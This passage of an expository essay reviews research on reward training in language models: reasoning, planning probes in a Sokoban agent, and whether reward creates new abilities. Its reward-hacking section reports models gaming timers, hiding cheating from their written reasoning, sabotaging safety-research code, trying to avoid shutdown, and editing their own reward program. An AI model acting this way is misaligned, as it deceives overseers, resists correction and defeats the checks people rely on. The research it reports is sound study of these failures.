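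A model with frozen parameters can still learn in some ways. The recurrent network from 2018 kept adapting to new rounds of the two-step task after its parameters were fixed, and Javed accepts that a language model's state changes as it reads. He thinks this is no substitute for changing the parameters, and the finding that some models could form a map of a word grid but not use it lends his view some support. It is still unclear whether a long enough context could replace changes to the parameters.

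### Reward from the beginning

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, think the problem starts before reward training, when a model learns to predict text. Most text records the results of people's thinking without the thinking itself. A network trained to predict it can learn superficial patterns, such as that an equals sign tends to follow a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. They suspect that this gives a model habits that later reward training can't undo. They want models to learn reasoning by reward from scratch and to keep factual knowledge in a separate memory.

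Their precedent is Go, where AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned from reward, and AlphaZero, which skipped the human games, surpassed it. The programs also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a 9×9 board. The agent trained only by reward won every game against one that imitated expert games. Against agents that imitated experts and then learned from reward, it won 66% or 92% of the time, depending on how heavily those agents were penalized for straying from what they had first learned.

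That looks like evidence against the penalty more than against imitation. The same kind of penalty keeps a language model close to its pretrained version, and an agent penalized for departing from human play will play more like a human. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same best policy. But they say removing it usually isn't feasible for language models, because the model starts to produce gibberish that still earns reward.

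They also tested a small language model on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles:

| Training after pretraining | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Reward only | 94% | 93% |
| Imitating bare answers, then reward | 100% | 80% |

After learning to imitate answers without reasoning, the model answered immediately instead of working through the problem, so reward had no reasoning to strengthen. This is a good reason not to train a model on answers alone. But all three versions had been pretrained on text, so the experiment can't show that pretraining itself does harm, and the most successful version depended on pretraining.

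Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to do what they propose at scale. With a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, random output would almost never earn a reward. They suggest starting with artificial games that use only a few symbols, and hope that the reasoning skills learned there would carry over to language.

### A model-free agent that plans

Reward alone has produced something like reasoning in a simpler setting, the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a maze onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by a model-free method, from 250 million transitions on 8×8 boards with four boxes. A person making one move per second would need almost eight years to play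 that much.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and it does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Researchers already knew that such networks behave like planners. They solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, and they outperform MuZero at Sokoban, but elaborate heuristics might also explain these results.

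Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the network's memory at that square alone. The first was the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the second was the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off it.

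These probes far outperformed ones given the board itself. Giving them the surrounding squares of the network's memory as well barely helped, so the network seems to store its plans square by square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though the paths often had a flaw.

The paths also changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the network first planned a short, impossible route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box from one target to another. The network extended several paths at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plan predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

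The small chess models had shown that a network can contain a readable representation of the board without using it, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the agent's memory to remove the plan to take the short route and to point the planned first step along the long one. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

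| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Box goes the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

(The figures are the share of levels that the agent solved by the longer route.)

The effect of the random edits varied a lot between probes, so the exact gaps are uncertain, especially for boxes in the first layer. Overall, though, the agent clearly acts on the plan that the probes detect. The agent's ability to use extra thinking time appeared at about the same point in training as these plans.

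So strengthening whatever earned reward can produce a system that plans before it moves. Conditioning explains how this agent learned, but does not accurately describe how it chooses. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from selected examples. The probes also found only the consequences of the agent's intended actions, not a general transition model that could predict the result of any action. However, the agent did revise its plans in unfamiliar levels where walls appeared and disappeared, as the planner in the maze did when the door closed.

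We shouldn't expect model-free training to produce planning everywhere. The CoinRun agent also learned by a model-free method, but a tendency to go right explained nearly everything it did. Failing to plan ahead hurts an agent much more in Sokoban, and a grid-shaped memory with repeated computation suits the game well. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different design, but they did not establish whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

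### When does it pay to think?

The Sokoban agent thinks inside its network, but a language model can also think by writing, and reward training encourages this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer over training as it began to check its work and try other approaches, and its score on a difficult math competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It is a little odd that training encourages written reasoning, since the reasoning itself earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world.

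Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study the puzzle with what they call a *thought MDP*. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a thought state τ that the agent can change by taking a thought action c. An ordinary action a changes the environment from s to s′, while a thought changes only τ to τ′. If the agent follows its present policy afterward, the two are worth

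q(s, τ, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′, τ)]

q(s, τ, c) = γv(s, τ′)

An optimal policy never thinks, because thinking delays reward. If an agent thinks for k steps and then acts in a way worth v, the discounted value of the whole sequence is only γᵏv, whereas acting that way immediately would be worth v.

But a learner doesn't have the best possible policy yet. Suppose a rat has bad habits at a junction, so that its best move followed by those habits is worth 0.40. If it first recalled where the food is, it would act differently and its prospects would be worth 0.73. With γ at 0.9, stopping to think is worth 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, which is more than 0.40, so a learner that is improving its policy will choose to think. Once the rat has learned to make the right turn without thinking, the turn is worth 0.73 and thinking only wastes time.

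Hanna and Corrado prove that this condition is general. An improvement to the policy replaces an action with a thought only if the agent would already do better after having that thought. The policy must therefore already contain the better behavior, and reward teaches the agent to use thoughts to trigger it.

To test whether language models meet the condition, the researchers gave 11 of them sums of five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, none got more than 8% right. When the researchers supplied the correct partial sums, leaving each model with a single addition to do, Qwen2.5-7B went from 5% to 96% and Llama-2-7B from 0% to 49%. The result shows that the right thoughts would help these models, but not how often the models would produce them.

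A second experiment tested whether an agent could find the right thoughts by itself. A network first learned by imitation to walk to one corner of a small grid after the symbol A, and to the opposite corner after the symbol B. It then got reward only for visiting the two corners in order. The network could output A or B as a thought at any time, with no effect on the grid, and it learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. An otherwise identical network that couldn't output the symbols learned much more slowly. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, even when they could output the symbols.

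In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove that on some tasks, policies with more computing time do arbitrarily better than policies with less. They object to the idea that extra thinking helps only because of what an agent learned in pretraining. The claim that the best policy never thinks assumes that a policy can store the right action for every situation, however hard that action is to work out, but real networks do a limited amount of computation per decision.

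They also trained networks from scratch on 31 tasks. Running the same layer several times before each action generally improved performance, and on tasks longer than those in training, these networks did better than ones with up to five times as many parameters. The number of repetitions was fixed, so the networks never had to choose to think. The two results are therefore compatible. More computation can help any learner, but an agent will choose a thought for the sake of reward only if the thought leads to something useful.

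### New abilities or better choices?

If reward mostly calls up what a language model could already do, then the pretrained model, known as the *base model*, should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

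pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and a reward-trained model always solves six of them and never the other four, the reward-trained model is far ahead with one attempt per problem, at 60% against 1%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 92% on average, while the reward-trained model would still solve 60%.

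Yue and colleagues found that reward training improved language models' results on the first attempt, but base models caught up and often did better when allowed many attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote. Six popular reward-training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one could give it new ways of reasoning.

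A model given many attempts can succeed partly by luck. Answers in the AIME, a US math competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and the reward-trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts.

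Others argued that reward training had been too short or too narrow. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on math, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. In some areas of math where the base model was already good, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

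Ordinary training tends to stay within the base model's range because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can get around this limit. Once the model has learned to solve slightly easier problems, it may sometimes solve one that it always failed before.

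Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They gave 120 AIME problems to a base model with 4 billion parameters and to a reward-trained version of it. They then had the base model write the answers but replaced its token whenever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

| Who writes the answer | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
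|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the reward-trained model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The reward-trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain from reward training. Most of the rest came from later choices. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't have the same effect, and making the base model choose its most likely continuations more often brought no gain on these problems. So the reward-trained model had learned something about which choices to make at certain points.

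Four percent is also a lot of help. The answers averaged over 6,000 tokens, so the base model got help about 250 times per problem, and the reward-trained model had to process the whole answer as it was written to determine when help was needed. A model that has the individual skills but needs this much guidance in using them can't be said to know how to solve the problem.

With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the reward-trained model solved 61.4%. Reward training had made the model more accurate but somewhat less varied. The mixture took only a few choices from the reward-trained model and kept more of both accuracy and variety.

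As of late 2026, both sides have a case. In small models with standard training, most of the gain comes from choosing better among things the base model could already do. Longer or better-organized training can sometimes add abilities the base model lacked. The two sides also mean different things by "ability". A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, has the ability in a sense, but not one that is useful to an agent that must act once. The theorem about general agents likewise concerns reliable success. By that standard, training that raises the chance of success from 1% to 60% creates a new competence, even if the base model could already perform every step.

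### When reward and task come apart

Training that improves whatever earns reward will also improve ways of earning it without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. In June 2025 the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, it altered the timer so that the program always appeared fast. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behavior, it answered no all ten times. So o3 acted against the user's wishes even though its model of them was good enough to answer this question correctly.

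A language model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it chose its answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model in training often wrote openly about its plans to cheat. When they penalized it for this, it went on cheating but largely stopped mentioning it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder problem on ordinary reasoning tasks. Rewarding correct answers made models more accurate, but it didn't reliably make their answers depend more on the reasoning they had written. A little imitation training beforehand, or an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer, fixed this. A model that writes out a plan may therefore be choosing its answer in some other way, and we can't tell which from the rewards that produced the plan.

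In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

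When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The rewarded actions were much the same in both cases, and only their meaning had changed. This is hard to explain if reward merely strengthens a link between a situation and a response, unless "situation" includes what the model takes its instructions to imply. Presumably the model had learned from text that people who cheat when they shouldn't tend to do other bad things, and reward training moved it toward that sort of character.

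Reward isn't necessary for this kind of spread, because training a model to predict examples can also produce behavior that looks like a result of reward training. In August 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a score, such as stuffing a poem with words a grader checked for. The model went on to game scores in new settings and sometimes tried to avoid being shut down.

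These models pursued high scores in some sense, but that isn't enough to meet Turner's test of whether a system wants reward itself. In a 2024 Anthropic study that came closer, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the program that computed its reward. The model edited the program to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a comparison model without the training never did so in 100,000 attempts. If the edits show a desire for reward, then such a desire can arise from training on easier forms of cheating, but it was very rare even when the researchers had set out to encourage it.

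### Open problems and freelance work

These flaws coexist with great competence. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computational complexity theory. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

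Progress on practical work has been almost as fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its newly announced Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

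A system that produces a new proof can't have recalled it from the training text. But the proof could still have come from selection in the sense of Yue and colleagues, since a base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof that nobody has written. These results show that the systems do more than repeat what they have read, but they don't help settle whether reward training creates new abilities.

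Developers trained all these systems by prediction and then by reward, and dividing the credit between the two may not make sense. Suppose a system would succeed 1% of the time with pretraining alone, never with reward training alone, and 60% of the time with both. Adding reward training to the pretrained model raises the success rate by 59 percentage points, and adding pretraining to the reward-trained model raises it by 60. These gains add up to far more than 60 points because each kind of training makes the other effective.

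Much of the success in mathematics may also come from neither reward conditioning nor a learned world model. A program that checks proofs can reliably pick out the one correct attempt in a thousand, so trying a wide range of ideas matters more than being right the first time. As Sutton points out, the effect of each mathematical step is also known in advance, so a system can search without learning a transition model. Freelance projects have no such checker, and an agent usually has to judge for itself whether the work is finished. Competence in either mathematics or freelance work is therefore weak evidence of competence in the other.

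A company could learn more by testing its models from before reward training on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because developers now include material in the earlier stages of training that prepares a model for reward. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for some of its math experiments because the Qwen models' pretraining data had already improved their math, which would have made it harder to tell what they learned from reward.
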